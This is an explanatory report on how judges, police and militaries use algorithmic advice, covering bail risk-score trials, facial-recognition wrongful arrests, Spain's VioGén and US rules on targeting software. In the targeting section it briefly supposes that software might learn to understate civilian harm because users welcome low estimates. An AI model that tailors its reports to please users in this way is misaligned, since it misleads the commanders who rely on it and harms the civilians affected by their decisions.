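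Albright's evidence that recommendations do more than inform judges is stronger than the evidence that they work by giving judges cover. Judges may have followed the recommendation because they respected the legislature's wishes, or because following it was easier than giving a reason for rejecting it. Either motive would have produced a similar rise in lenient bail. If cover is the explanation, it may also depend on who makes the recommendation, since a judge can blame a state legislature more convincingly than a software company.

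### Why Virginia's judges departed from the scores

Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied felony sentencing in Virginia, where judges received defendants' risk scores. The scores influenced judges' decisions, and an earlier version of the paper reports longer sentences for defendants with high scores and shorter ones for those with low scores. But the researchers found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

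The state had explicitly intended the scores to reduce the prison population. The overall incarceration rate didn't fall, according to the abstract of Stevenson's talk in *HDSI's 5th Anniversary Keynote* (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, 2021). Some defendants received shorter sentences, but others received longer ones.

Judges departed from the scores systematically, notably by being lenient with young defendants. Young people tend to score high because they reoffend more often, but courts have long given them lighter sentences because they consider young people less to blame for what they do. A judge who gave a short sentence to a 19-year-old with a high score may have agreed entirely with the prediction. Following the scores strictly would have removed that leniency.

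Overrides at sentencing are hard to evaluate because a sentence may serve several purposes, including punishment, and a risk score covers only one of them. Bail is a better test because the law gives judges a much narrower task, which is to release as many people as they can without too many missed court dates or new crimes.

### The outcomes nobody sees

Even in bail cases, a judge's decisions determine which outcomes researchers can observe. Researchers can see whether a released defendant commits a crime, but not whether a jailed one would have if released. This selective-labels problem makes it hard to tell whether an algorithm would have made better decisions.

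Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants. An algorithm would also release 80, but not exactly the same ones.

| Defendants (invented figures) | Judge | Algorithm | Known misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | Releases | Would release | 9 |
| 10 | Releases | Would jail | 3 |
| 10 | Jails | Would release | Unknown |
| 10 | Jails | Would jail | Unknown |

The judge's misconduct rate is 12 out of 80, or 15%. The algorithm's is between 9 and 19 out of 80, or 11% to 24%, because the judge jailed the ten people in the third row and no one knows how many would have offended if released. The algorithm's rate is lower than the judge's only if fewer than three of them would have. Leaving all ten out would give the algorithm a rate of 9 out of 70, or 13%, but that comparison would be unfair if the judge had jailed them for good reasons that weren't in the algorithm's data.

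A randomised trial solves part of the problem. If chance determines whether the judge sees the algorithm's advice, the cases with and without it should contain about the same proportion of people who would offend if released, even though nobody knows that proportion. Suppose 12 released defendants offend per 100 cases without the advice, and 10 per 100 with it. The judge must have detained about two more would-be offenders per 100 cases when shown the advice, whatever the true total. Researchers can also count the people detained in each set of cases, and so work out whether the advice led to more or fewer mistakes.

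### The Dane County trial

Imai, Greiner and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), they describe it as the first real-world randomised test, to their knowledge, of how risk scores affect judges' decisions. The tool, the Public Safety Assessment, uses age and criminal history to score a defendant's risk of missing court, committing a new crime or committing a new violent crime. A formula turns the scores into a recommendation for cash bail or a signature bond, which is release without a deposit. The researchers randomly selected the cases in which the judge saw the scores and recommendation.

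*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses 1,891 cases from the trial. The researchers had the tool's recommendation for every case, including those where the judge didn't see it. The percentages below come from their counts.

| | Judge didn't see the recommendation | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
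| Cash bail when the tool recommended cash bail | 43% | 52% |
| Cash bail when the tool recommended a signature bond | 15% | 11% |
| Cash bail overall | 25% | 26% |

The judge's decisions matched the tool's recommendations almost 70% of the time even when the judge did not see them. Showing the recommendations raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0), which reduced disagreements by about a fifth. To match the tool, some decisions shifted towards cash bail and others away from it, so its overall use barely changed.

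The extra agreement didn't make the decisions detectably more accurate. Ben-Michael and colleagues counted a decision as an error if the judge imposed cash bail on someone who would have behaved well on a signature bond, or gave a signature bond to someone who then misbehaved. The total error rate was about the same with and without the recommendation.

The researchers also estimated what would have happened if the tool had decided alone. Because the trial never let it do so, the selective-labels problem applied again and they could calculate only a range. Even so, the tool would clearly have imposed more unnecessary cash bail than the judge did, especially on non-white defendants. For new violent crime, the judge did better even if one unnecessary cash bail is considered only about a third as bad as one missed offender. Llama 3, a chatbot model far weaker than today's, was also too harsh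 when the researchers gave it the same facts.

Following the tool looked worthwhile only for defendants with many risk factors. Showing the judge the recommendation only when it helped would have cut the error rate by about one percentage point compared with never showing it. These are interim results from about 40% of the cases in the trial, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them as an illustration of their method.

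### Which judges improve on the algorithm

The judge in Dane County did better than the tool, but most judges in a large mid-Atlantic city did worse than theirs. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases that 62 bail judges handled in that city between October 2016 and March 2020. A locally developed tool scored each defendant's risk of a new arrest from 1 to 6 and recommended detention only at a score of 6.

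Release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points where the tool's advice changed from release to detention, so the recommendation had some influence. But judges overrode the tool in 18% of cases, detaining 12% of the people it recommended releasing and releasing 54% of those it recommended detaining.

Some of those overrides may simply reflect a preference for releasing more or fewer people. To separate that preference from skill, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked how much misconduct would have followed if the algorithm had released the 80% with the lowest scores.

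The researchers still had to estimate how the people in jail would have behaved if released. Cases reached judges more or less at random, so each judge saw a similar mix of defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given score, so the misconduct rate among the people they released was close to the true rate for everyone below that score. The researchers combined these rates with the pattern across stricter judges. Without the random assignment, they could have concluded only that between 0% and 98% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

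With it, they estimated that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, while the other 10%, about six judges, did better. Nearly 70% of judges did no better than chance at choosing which recommendations to override. Overall, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%.

The better judges resembled the rest in their demographics, politics and years of experience. They also overrode the algorithm about as often, for people with similar scores and records. But they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement, and they seemed to make better use of information that the algorithm didn't have:

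- In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and what a defendant could afford. The weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.
- The weaker judges paid too much attention to weak predictors, such as an out-of-state address, and too little to the serious warnings that court staff sometimes added to a file.
- They set money bail more often, while the better judges more often required treatment or counselling.
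- After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, the weaker judges became much more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants.

Angelova and colleagues call this evidence suggestive. It gives some hope that training could help, since a court could teach judges to ask what a defendant can afford before setting bail. Letting only the best judges override the algorithm would be harder, because most estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to show which judges are best.

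The results from Dane County and the mid-Atlantic city conflict less than they seem to. In Dane County, Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the tool with its existing cut-off, which recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge imposed it in about 25%. A tool can rank defendants well and still detain too many of them if officials set its cut-off too low. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, which removed that difference. Their result therefore supports the algorithm's ranking of defendants, while the Dane County result partly reflects where officials set the cut-off.

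Judges in both places often rejected the recommendations. The Dane County judge decided against the recommendation in about a quarter of the cases where it was shown, and the mid-Atlantic judges released most of the people the tool would have detained. But the best and worst judges in the mid-Atlantic city overrode the algorithm at similar rates, so ranking them by override rate would not have told them apart.

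## Do police treat machine output as a lead or as an answer?

Judges may follow a bail recommendation without looking for further evidence, but under typical policies American police may treat a facial recognition match only as a lead, meaning a reason to investigate someone. Officers need other evidence to establish probable cause, the level of suspicion that the US Constitution requires for an arrest.

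### From a photograph to an arrest

A face search starts with a probe image, often a still from a security camera. Software compares the face with stored photographs and returns the most similar ones as candidates, often in ranked order. People carry out all the later steps. In the table, the steps up to the detective's investigation follow NYPD's *Facial Recognition* (2026), the New York police policy of 4 February. The table then adds the line-up and the warrant, which are common in American cases.

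| Step | What happens | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Probe image | A detective submits a picture of an unknown person | The face may be blurred or partly covered |
| Search | Software returns a pool of candidates | The culprit's photograph may not be in the collection |
| Examiner's choice | A trained examiner compares features such as ears, chin, scars and tattoos | Two different people can look alike |
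| Review | Other examiners and a supervisor check the choice | They are comparing the same two faces |
| Investigation | The detective looks for other evidence | The detective may stop at the match |
| Line-up | A witness looks at the candidate's photograph among others | The witness may pick the candidate for looking like the culprit |
| Warrant | A judge assesses whether there is probable cause | The application may not mention the search |

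Software can return candidates even when the culprit isn't in the collection it searches. New York's collection holds only arrest and parole photographs, so if police there have never arrested the culprit, any candidate is likely to be the wrong person. The order of the list can also mislead an examiner. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) cites a 2012 study in which fingerprint examiners were more likely to declare a false match with prints at the top of a computer's list.

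### The rule that a match is only a lead

The *Face Recognition Policy Development Template* (2017), a model for state and local agencies from the US Justice Department's Bureau of Justice Assistance, treats search results as advisory. They are not a positive identification, and they don't establish probable cause without further investigation. New York's policy applies the same rule, and examiners there must state it in a notice attached to every report of a possible match.

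Laperruque (2025), in *Status of State Laws on Facial Recognition Surveillance*, counted seven states with a version of the rule in law, forbidding police to arrest someone with a match as the "sole basis": Alabama, Colorado, Maine, Maryland, Montana, Virginia and Washington. New Jersey was still considering new limits in November 2026. The sponsors first wanted to understand how police use the technology, according to Janoski (2026) in *NJ lawmakers want safeguards for police use of AI, facial recognition software*.

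Laperruque objects that even if a match cannot be the sole basis for an arrest, it could still be the overwhelming reason for one. Nebraska's rule on insurers has the same weakness.

The Maryland General Assembly's *Chapter 808 (Senate Bill 182)* (2024) is stricter. It lets police use a facial recognition match to show probable cause only with "additional, independently obtained evidence" that establishes probable cause or a positive identification. Read literally, the law requires the other evidence to be sufficient by itself, which would make the match legally unnecessary. Police may run searches only for listed serious crimes, and a trained person must verify each result. Before a line-up, officers may not tell the witness that software picked out the suspect.

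The statute leaves open whether the witness's choice counts as independent evidence. The American Civil Liberties Union of Maryland told the state police in August 2024 that a search followed by a line-up was not enough for probable cause.

In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky, S. Chad Meredith, found a similar rule in the Constitution. He let Alain Vizcay Osorio sue Ryan Kilmer, a Florence police detective, over Osorio's arrest for cheque fraud. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) quotes the ruling that police may not arrest someone on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". Prosecutors had dropped the charges after Osorio showed that he wasn't at the bank. Kilmer denies wrongdoing, and the court has not yet decided the facts. Osorio's complaint alleges that Kilmer's department already had a policy of treating face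 recognition matches only as leads.

### How officers used their matches

The Post's reporters identified 75 police departments that use facial recognition, 40 of which shared records of cases that led to arrests. Records from only 23 departments were detailed enough to show whether officers had looked for other evidence. At 15 of those 23, officers had arrested people without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime, in most cases against their own department's policy.

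This shows that officers in more than a few departments broke the rule, but not how often they broke it, because a department with one such arrest counts the same as a department with fifty. Not all the suspects were innocent. In Florence, police arrested four people on uncorroborated matches, and one pleaded guilty to theft. The local prosecutor told The Washington Post that officers must be free to use "common sense and available methods".

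Some officers took the output as an answer. One police report called an uncorroborated result a "100% match". By contrast, federal investigators of the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol gathered phone locations and social media posts as well as face matches, and the investigation led to more than 1,200 convictions.

Nobody knows how many innocent people police have arrested after a facial recognition search. The ACLU counts at least 14 publicly known cases, according to BridgeDetroit, a local news site. The Washington Post reviewed records of more than 1,000 investigations and found that many defendants never learn that police ran a search (*Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests*, 2024).

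Detroit police arrested Robert Williams over the theft of watches from a shop after a person had checked the results of a facial recognition search. Jennifer Coulson, a trained examiner for the state of Michigan, chose Williams from hundreds of photographs that the software returned. She testified in 2023 that she "loved" the pattern of his facial hair and the thickness of his lips. A shop employee who had not been present at the theft then picked him from six photographs.

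The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023) alleges that the probe image was grainy and badly lit and that the thief was not facing the camera. It also quotes Detroit's former police chief, James Craig, who estimated that the software used alone would misidentify people 96% of the time. Craig's estimate supports human review, but the human reviewer in this case chose the wrong man.

In September 2023, a casino's system in Reno, Nevada, flagged Jason Killinger as a man the casino had banned for falling asleep on the premises. Killinger was carrying several identity documents in a different name from the banned man's, including a driving licence with his own photograph. The officer, Richard Jager, suspected that Killinger had help from someone at the licensing agency. Jager's sergeant told him to make the arrest and check Killinger's fingerprints. This looks like the strong form of automation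 bias that Jovchevski and colleagues describe, since Jager saw the contrary evidence and accepted the match anyway.

Jager testified in January 2026 that the arrest should never have happened and that the match had needed corroboration, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*. Killinger's lawyers also allege that untrained Reno officers made thousands of unlawful arrests this way. That claim is unproven, but Jager testified that officers customarily accepted matches from reputable businesses.

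Police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, arrested Robert Dillon on a charge of trying to lure a child at a McDonald's. Most of the claims against the police have not been proven. According to the ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026), the officer's warrant application left out the poor quality of the probe image, Dillon's denial, differences between his appearance and the suspect's, and a licence-plate search suggesting that his vehicles had not been in the county around the time of the incident. The suspect was supposedly a regular at the restaurant, but Dillon lived in Fort Myers, at the other end of the state.

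The Pinellas County sheriff's office, another defendant, supplied the face comparison. It argued in court that results are never "matches" and that the officer was wrong to find probable cause, according to Biometric Update's *US police facial recognition pioneer blames user error for wrongful arrest*. The sheriff's office has an interest in blaming the officer rather than its own system, and its argument is not an admission by Jacksonville Beach.

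A judge can't discount a face match that police leave out of a warrant application. In a Cleveland murder case, police got a warrant to search Qeyeon Tolbert's home without telling the judge that they had relied on facial recognition, according to the ACLU of Ohio. The trial judge later excluded the evidence they found in the search, and prosecutors appealed.

### Why a line-up may not corroborate a match

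After a face search, police often show a witness the candidate's photograph. But the software selected that candidate for looking like the culprit, so a witness who picks the same person may only be confirming the resemblance. Gary Wells, a psychologist at Iowa State University who studies eyewitnesses, told The Washington Post that police may in effect "trick" a witness this way without realising it.

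An invented example shows how much this matters. Police think there is a 50% chance that their suspect is guilty, and they show a witness six photographs. If the suspect is guilty, the witness picks that photograph 70% of the time. If the suspect is innocent and looks no more like the culprit than the other five people do, a guessing witness picks the suspect one time in six. An innocent person whom software selected for resemblance might be picked 60% of the time. The chance of guilt after the witness picks the suspect is:

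$$P(\text{guilty} \mid \text{picked}) = \frac{0.5 \times P(\text{picked} \mid \text{guilty})}{0.5 \times P(\text{picked} \mid \text{guilty}) + 0.5 \times P(\text{picked} \mid \text{innocent})}$$

| Invented figures | Suspect found through other evidence | Suspect found through a face search |
|---|---|---|
| Picked if guilty | 70% | 70% |
| Picked if innocent | 17% | 60% |
| Chance of guilt before the line-up | 50% | 50% |
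| Chance of guilt after the witness picks the suspect | 81% | 54% |

The witness does the same thing in both columns, but in the second the witness's action tells police almost nothing. Better software won't necessarily help, because if the culprit isn't in the collection, a better search may find a closer look-alike. Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn't with the biometrics* suggests that the software may be "too good at its job".

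Christopher Gatlin's case near St. Louis combined this problem with a badly run line-up. The probe image showed a man in a hood and surgical mask. The victim, Michael Feldman, had a brain injury from the attack and remembered almost nothing. He first pointed to another man's photograph, then chose Gatlin after a detective encouraged him to imagine the men in a stocking cap.

Police had no other evidence when they filed their complaint. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he cut off an ankle monitor while on release. In 2024 a judge excluded the identification and prosecutors dropped the charges. When asked in court whether this was a reliable way to identify a suspect, the lead detective said no.

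A fair line-up would have avoided the prompting but not the resemblance. In a brief supporting Porcha Woodruff, whom Detroit police had also wrongly arrested, the ACLU (2024) argued more broadly that a witness identification resting only on a face search is inherently suggestive. The ACLU opposes all police use of the technology, but its point about line-ups holds even if some use is acceptable.

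Evidence that does not depend on the face is much more useful. In Woodbridge, New Jersey, police arrested Nijeer Parks although DNA and fingerprints from the scene pointed to someone else. In Miami the software correctly identified Jason Vernau in a bank's security video, but the bank had sent police the wrong clip, and Vernau had been cashing a legitimate cheque for $1,500. Comparing his face more carefully would only have confirmed the match, but checking the time of the transaction would have cleared him.

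### Detroit after the settlement

From 2019, Detroit's policy allowed police to use a match as a lead but not as the sole basis for an arrest. An analyst had to verify each match and a supervisor had to approve it. Police still arrested Woodruff in February 2023 on suspicion of robbery and carjacking, when she was eight months pregnant.

In June 2024 the city settled Williams's lawsuit for $300,000 and accepted stricter terms, which BridgeDetroit and Laperruque describe:

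- Police may not arrest someone solely because of a face search.
- They need independent and reliable evidence linking a suspect to the crime before holding a line-up.
- The line-up must use a different photograph from the one the search returned, and officers may not tell the witness about the match.
- Officers must have training before they use the technology.
- Defendants must receive details of any search.
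- The department must audit every case since 2017 in which it used facial recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.

Detroit's requirement for evidence before a line-up is the most important change. Police there must first find some reason besides the match to think that the person committed the crime. Maryland bans telling the witness about the match, which prevents one kind of suggestion, but the witness still sees someone who looks like the culprit.

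Detroit police now run very few facial recognition searches. The figures for 2021 onwards come from Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*, and those for 2020 from BridgeDetroit.

| Year | Searches | Results |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 115 | About 69 possible matches (60%) |
| 2021 | 136 | Not reported |
| 2023 | 100 | Not reported |
| 2024 | 28 | Not reported |
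| 2025 | 9 | 1 investigative lead (11%) |

The department credits the new rules, which took effect in August 2024. That is plausible, because a match saves officers less work if they need independent evidence before they can hold a line-up. But two other people had sued the city over misidentification, so the department had strong reason to avoid another such case whatever its policy allowed.

The drop in the share of searches that produced a result is also unlikely to be due to chance. If the 2020 rate had still applied, there would have been less than a 1% chance of nine searches producing at most one result. Examiners may have become stricter, or police may now save the technology for cases with poor images and no other leads. A "possible match" in 2020 may also not mean quite the same thing as an "investigative lead" in 2025.

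The fall shows that the department was willing to manage without most of its former searches. The department has no figures on how many arrests its searches led to, so the fall doesn't establish that there were fewer wrongful arrests. It also reveals little about whether officers now treat a match more sceptically, since they had only one lead to assess in 2025. The audit could show how officers used matches before the settlement. A spokesperson told BridgeDetroit that the department had finished the audit, but couldn't immediately supply a summary of the findings.

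### Human checks on live alerts

Unlike New York's police, London's use live facial recognition. Cameras scan faces in the street, software compares them with a watchlist, and officers check each alert before they approach anyone.

Fussey and Murray (2019), in *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology*, observed six of the force's early trials. Officers rejected 16 of 42 alerts as not credible, which probably spared some people a pointless stop. They accepted the other 26, lost four of those people in the crowd and stopped 22. The system had correctly identified only eight of the 22.

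The technology has improved much since then. According to the Metropolitan Police's own figures, the cameras scanned more than three million faces in the year to September 2025, and the force made 962 arrests after alerts. It counted ten false alerts, eight of them involving Black people. Ten is too few to measure bias precisely, but the imbalance is a reason to keep counting false alerts. As in the lung pathology trial, the low error rate is mostly due to the software.

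Checking a face match is difficult partly because the machine's answer changes how people see the faces. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (2020), Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin asked 376 volunteers to rate how similar pairs of faces were. Some saw a label with an earlier decision on whether the two faces belonged to the same person. The labels shifted their ratings by a full step on the scale.

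The volunteers were still comparing the faces, since they could tell matching from non-matching pairs equally well with and without labels. But a "same person" label lowered the similarity they needed to call two faces a match. The effect was about as large when they thought the earlier decision came from a human, even though they trusted humans less at this task. The volunteers were not trained examiners, but the result is a warning for any department whose second reviewer knows the first one's conclusion.

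Under Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act, an organisation that uses remote biometric identification may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. Separate verification is important because two people who confer may provide little more of a check than one person would.

The same provision makes an exception to the two-person check in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where the check is disproportionate under EU or national law. The exception could remove the safeguard where a mistake may lead to an arrest, although police cannot claim it simply because they are busy. Article 26(10) separately bars police from making a decision with adverse legal effects on someone based solely on a match from recorded images. This rule is close to the American sole-basis rule and shares its weakness. None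 of these duties will apply before December 2027.

Two people checking Vernau's face would have confirmed it twice.

### Spain's scores for domestic violence

Spanish police use VioGén, software that the Interior Ministry launched in 2007, to help decide which women to protect from violence by a partner or former partner. When a woman reports such violence, an officer fills in a questionnaire about matters such as threats, weapons and earlier attacks, and VioGén converts the answers into a risk level. Until 2025 the levels were negligible, low, medium, high and extreme, with more police protection at the higher levels. An officer could raise the level but not lower it.

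Officers could raise VioGén's score but not lower it, so the system was an arbiter rather than an adviser when they thought the score too high. This rule makes sense if failing to protect a woman in danger is worse than protecting one who is safe.

Officers rarely used their power to raise the software's risk level. The Eticas Foundation, a Spanish group that audits algorithms, reported in *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) that officers kept the level unchanged in 95% of cases. As with the rent agency's 97%, that figure alone can't show whether they thought about each case. Raising the level also committed colleagues to more patrols and checks, which may have discouraged officers from doing so.

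Lobna Hemid reported her husband to police in 2022. VioGén rated her risk as low, and police did not correct the score. Seven weeks after her report, he killed her. *An Algorithm Told Police She Was Safe* (Satariano and Toll Pifarré, 2024) describes her case and reports that 247 women had been killed by partners or former partners after a VioGén assessment. Court records for 98 of these killings show that the system had rated 55 of the women as negligible or low risk.

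The scores could have been useful and still produced that 56%. Suppose nine in ten women receive a low score, and the remaining tenth are seven times as likely to be killed. There would be nine deaths in the low group for every seven in the higher group, so the low group would account for 56% of the deaths. Police protection can also raise the figure by preventing killings among women with high scores, which leaves a larger share of the remaining deaths among women with low ones. This resembles the selective-labels problem in bail.

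The deaths show that a low score was no reason to stop investigating. An officer who noticed something the questionnaire missed could have raised the level, and the system depended on officers doing so.

The ministry introduced a successor, VioGén 2, in January 2025. VioGén 2 abolished the negligible level, so every woman with an active case is now rated at least low. This provides a minimum of protection even if the officer accepts the score without thinking, but it does not make officers more likely to notice when the software has wrongly rated a woman low.

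The ministry has told critics that more women would have died without VioGén. Juan José López Ossorio, a ministry psychologist who helped create the system, made that argument to Satariano and Toll Pifarré. The ministry also pointed out that only about 0.03% of the 814,000 women assessed had later been killed, and that repeat attacks had fallen from 40% of cases to about 15%. The first figure is weak evidence, because killings are rare among reported cases with or without software. The fall in repeat attacks is more impressive, but policing and the courts also changed over the 17 years it covers, and the figure doesn't show how much the scores contributed and how much the officers did.

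## What do military rules say about human judgment?

American military policy requires designers to build weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each attack. The policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current version of Directive 3000.09, which was first issued in 2012.

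The directive covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human input once someone has activated them. It also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has selected, such as a missile that homes in on a ship an officer has chosen. It doesn't apply to mines, cyber weapons or unarmed vehicles. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* points out that the directive binds only the Department of Defense and not the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad.

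### Judgment without approval of each strike

People can exercise the required judgment before the weapon finds a target. The directive requires a weapon to finish its attack within a time and area that fit the commander's intentions, or else stop or get more input from an operator. For example, a commander might send an armed drone to destroy radar vehicles in a 10-kilometre square for one hour, after checking that nothing else there looks like one. If the drone found and destroyed three, the attack could comply with the directive even though the commander chose the place, time and type of target but never saw the vehicles.

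The US government said in a 2018 paper for United Nations talks that no single level of human judgment suits every weapon, and that people can exercise judgment by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon.

The directive requires three senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three to approve them again before they enter service. Some weapons are exempt from this review, including supervised systems that protect a crewed ship by shooting down incoming missiles. The ship's crew is on the loop because missiles may arrive too fast for anyone to approve each shot.

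The Department of Defense has never clearly defined "appropriate". The phrase was already in *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), and the Arms Control Association noted that the 2023 version again left it unexplained. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original, writes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* that the 2023 version was the first major update. One argument for leaving the term vague is that a level of human involvement that is sensible for missile defence would be reckless for bombing a house. But the vagueness would make it hard for an investigator to show that anyone had breached the standard.

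Officials sometimes describe the directive as stricter than it is. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a department official claiming that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The 2023 text does not require a human in the loop in the usual sense of that phrase.

### Software that recommends targets

The directive excludes "systems that are not weapon systems". Software that analyzes satellite images and gives an officer a ranked list of targets isn't a weapon, so the directive doesn't govern it. The drone that picks out radar vehicles would normally need senior approval twice, but the directive would require no review of software that proposed 500 buildings for crewed aircraft to bomb.

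Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision Support Systems* that this gap is dangerous because the software shapes the decision before a person sees it. In their example, analysts receive a ranked list of targets, with a confidence level and an estimate of civilian harm for each. When one target prepares to move, the software suggests a strike with whatever aircraft are nearby, and notes that their bombs have a larger blast radius. A commander then decides with a lawyer's advice, but the software has supplied the options and the estimate of civilian harm that they are weighing.

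Those estimates could be wrong in ways that are hard to notice. An enemy might feed the system false sensor data. The system might have learned to rank targets that are easy to confirm above more important ones, or to understate civilian harm because its users welcome low estimates. Rosen and Anderson-Samways base these concerns on failures seen in experiments with advanced models, not on documented military cases.

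Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that planning a strike normally involves many specialists who check one another's work. Software may account for the same factors, he said, but it is very hard to see how it reached its answer (*Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*).

The Pentagon replies that the law already binds commanders, whatever tools they use. They may attack only military targets, must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military gain, and must take feasible precautions, including checking what they are about to hit. Targeting doctrine sets out the steps for planning an attack, and rules of engagement limit when and how forces may use force. The official quoted by NOTUS placed responsibility with "the human operator and the chain of command". The department's 2020 ethical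 principles also require people using AI of any kind to exercise appropriate "judgment and care", so some rules apply even where the directive leaves a gap.

This reply settles who is responsible, but not whether that person can check the recommendation. In a hypothetical case on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, an officer receives a strike recommendation from an ally's software with a confidence score of 0.94. The officer has 90 seconds to decide whether to authorise the strike, including 30 seconds for the lawyer. Even if 94 of every 100 such recommendations were right, the score wouldn't show whether this one was. The officer has full authority to refuse, but little of the time or information that European and British regulators would expect a reviewer to have.

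Commanders also can't test software during a battle. A review before the software enters service could find a fault that would otherwise mislead every commander who used it, which is probably the best reason to extend the directive. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want lawyers to review targeting software as they would a new weapon. The Cove also raises the question of whether lawyers should repeat the review whenever a company updates the underlying model.

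### The 2026 order and the proposals in Congress

In June 2026 President Trump gave the department 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and told it to review the directive every year after that. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), requires the update to respect "the chain of command and operational authorities". The order holds commanders accountable for lawful use but doesn't mention human judgment.

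The order also calls for a general policy on AI in national security systems, which may matter more for advisory software. That policy is to be as consistent as appropriate with M-25-21, the civilian memorandum that applies when an AI output is a principal basis for a decision. An AI target recommendation could easily meet that test.

The House Armed Services Committee proposed closing the gap in its version of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2027, which would require guidelines for AI intended to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force. The proposal expressly includes software that develops targets, matches weapons to them or recommends attacks. Clark called this a "big change". William Bender, a retired Air Force general, supports oversight but worries that Congress would be slow to loosen the restrictions as the software improves.

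The Senate committee's version focused on what people must be able to do with a system. The left column below follows the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The right column illustrates what each item could mean if the Pentagon applied it to software that only recommends targets.

| Senate committee's requirement | Possible meaning for targeting software |
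|---|---|
| Personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment | An officer considers each recommendation, though the bill doesn't specify how closely |
| Commanders and operators can exercise ultimate responsibility for the use of force | A commander who can refuse the recommendation answers for the strike |
| Human operators can supervise the system | Someone monitors the quality of the whole list as well as approving single targets |
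| People can intervene or terminate | Staff can withdraw a target after approval |
| Fail-safes allow manual control | Analysts can still build a target list without the software |
| Controllers receive adequate monitoring data | The officer can see how old the satellite images are |
| The system keeps records of target selection data and logic | Investigators can find out why it recommended a building |
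| Use complies with international law, rules of engagement and department policy | Little changes, because commanders already have this duty |
| The existing senior review becomes law | Officials approve the software before it enters service |
| Testers check performance in realistic conditions | They measure its errors when an enemy is trying to fool it |
| The department collects data on failures and near misses | Staff report a bad recommendation even if an officer caught it |
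| AI may not be used for a decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon | Software could still help choose nuclear targets |

The records and the near-miss data would add the most. Investigators could use the records to compare the recommendation with what the officer knew. The near-miss data would include errors that officers caught, which now go unrecorded, but not errors that nobody noticed.

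According to NOTUS, the Senate bill would also bar the military from using AI to plan attacks without appropriate human judgment, so in principle it covers advisory software. But it relies on the same undefined phrase as the directive. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI, and the office that would oversee the testing faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS that Congress could make a difference by putting the human role in decisions about using force into law. A law would also be harder for the next administration to change than a directive.

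On 8 December, negotiators released a compromise between the Senate Armed Services Committee's June bill and the version the House passed in July (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2026). The procurement and research titles of the compromise, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), include standards for autonomous defences against small drones and autonomy requirements for crewless surface vessels. No section heading in those two titles mentions human judgment or targeting software. Rules on either could appear elsewhere in the bill's nine divisions, so the headings don't show whether the committees' proposals survived.

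### Anthropic's contract limits

Companies can also restrict military AI through their contracts. Anthropic, which makes Claude, had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Anthropic rejected that language in February. In March Hegseth declared Claude a supply chain risk, and the department ordered its removal within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

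The Pentagon argued that it couldn't depend on software whose maker might object to a lawful operation. It cited Anthropic's ability to change the model and its safeguards, and an executive's questions about a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. An official said those questions raised doubts about whether the software might stop working. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding and said it had no remote "kill switch". The company had refused the new terms because of concerns about mass surveillance and autonomous armed drones (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

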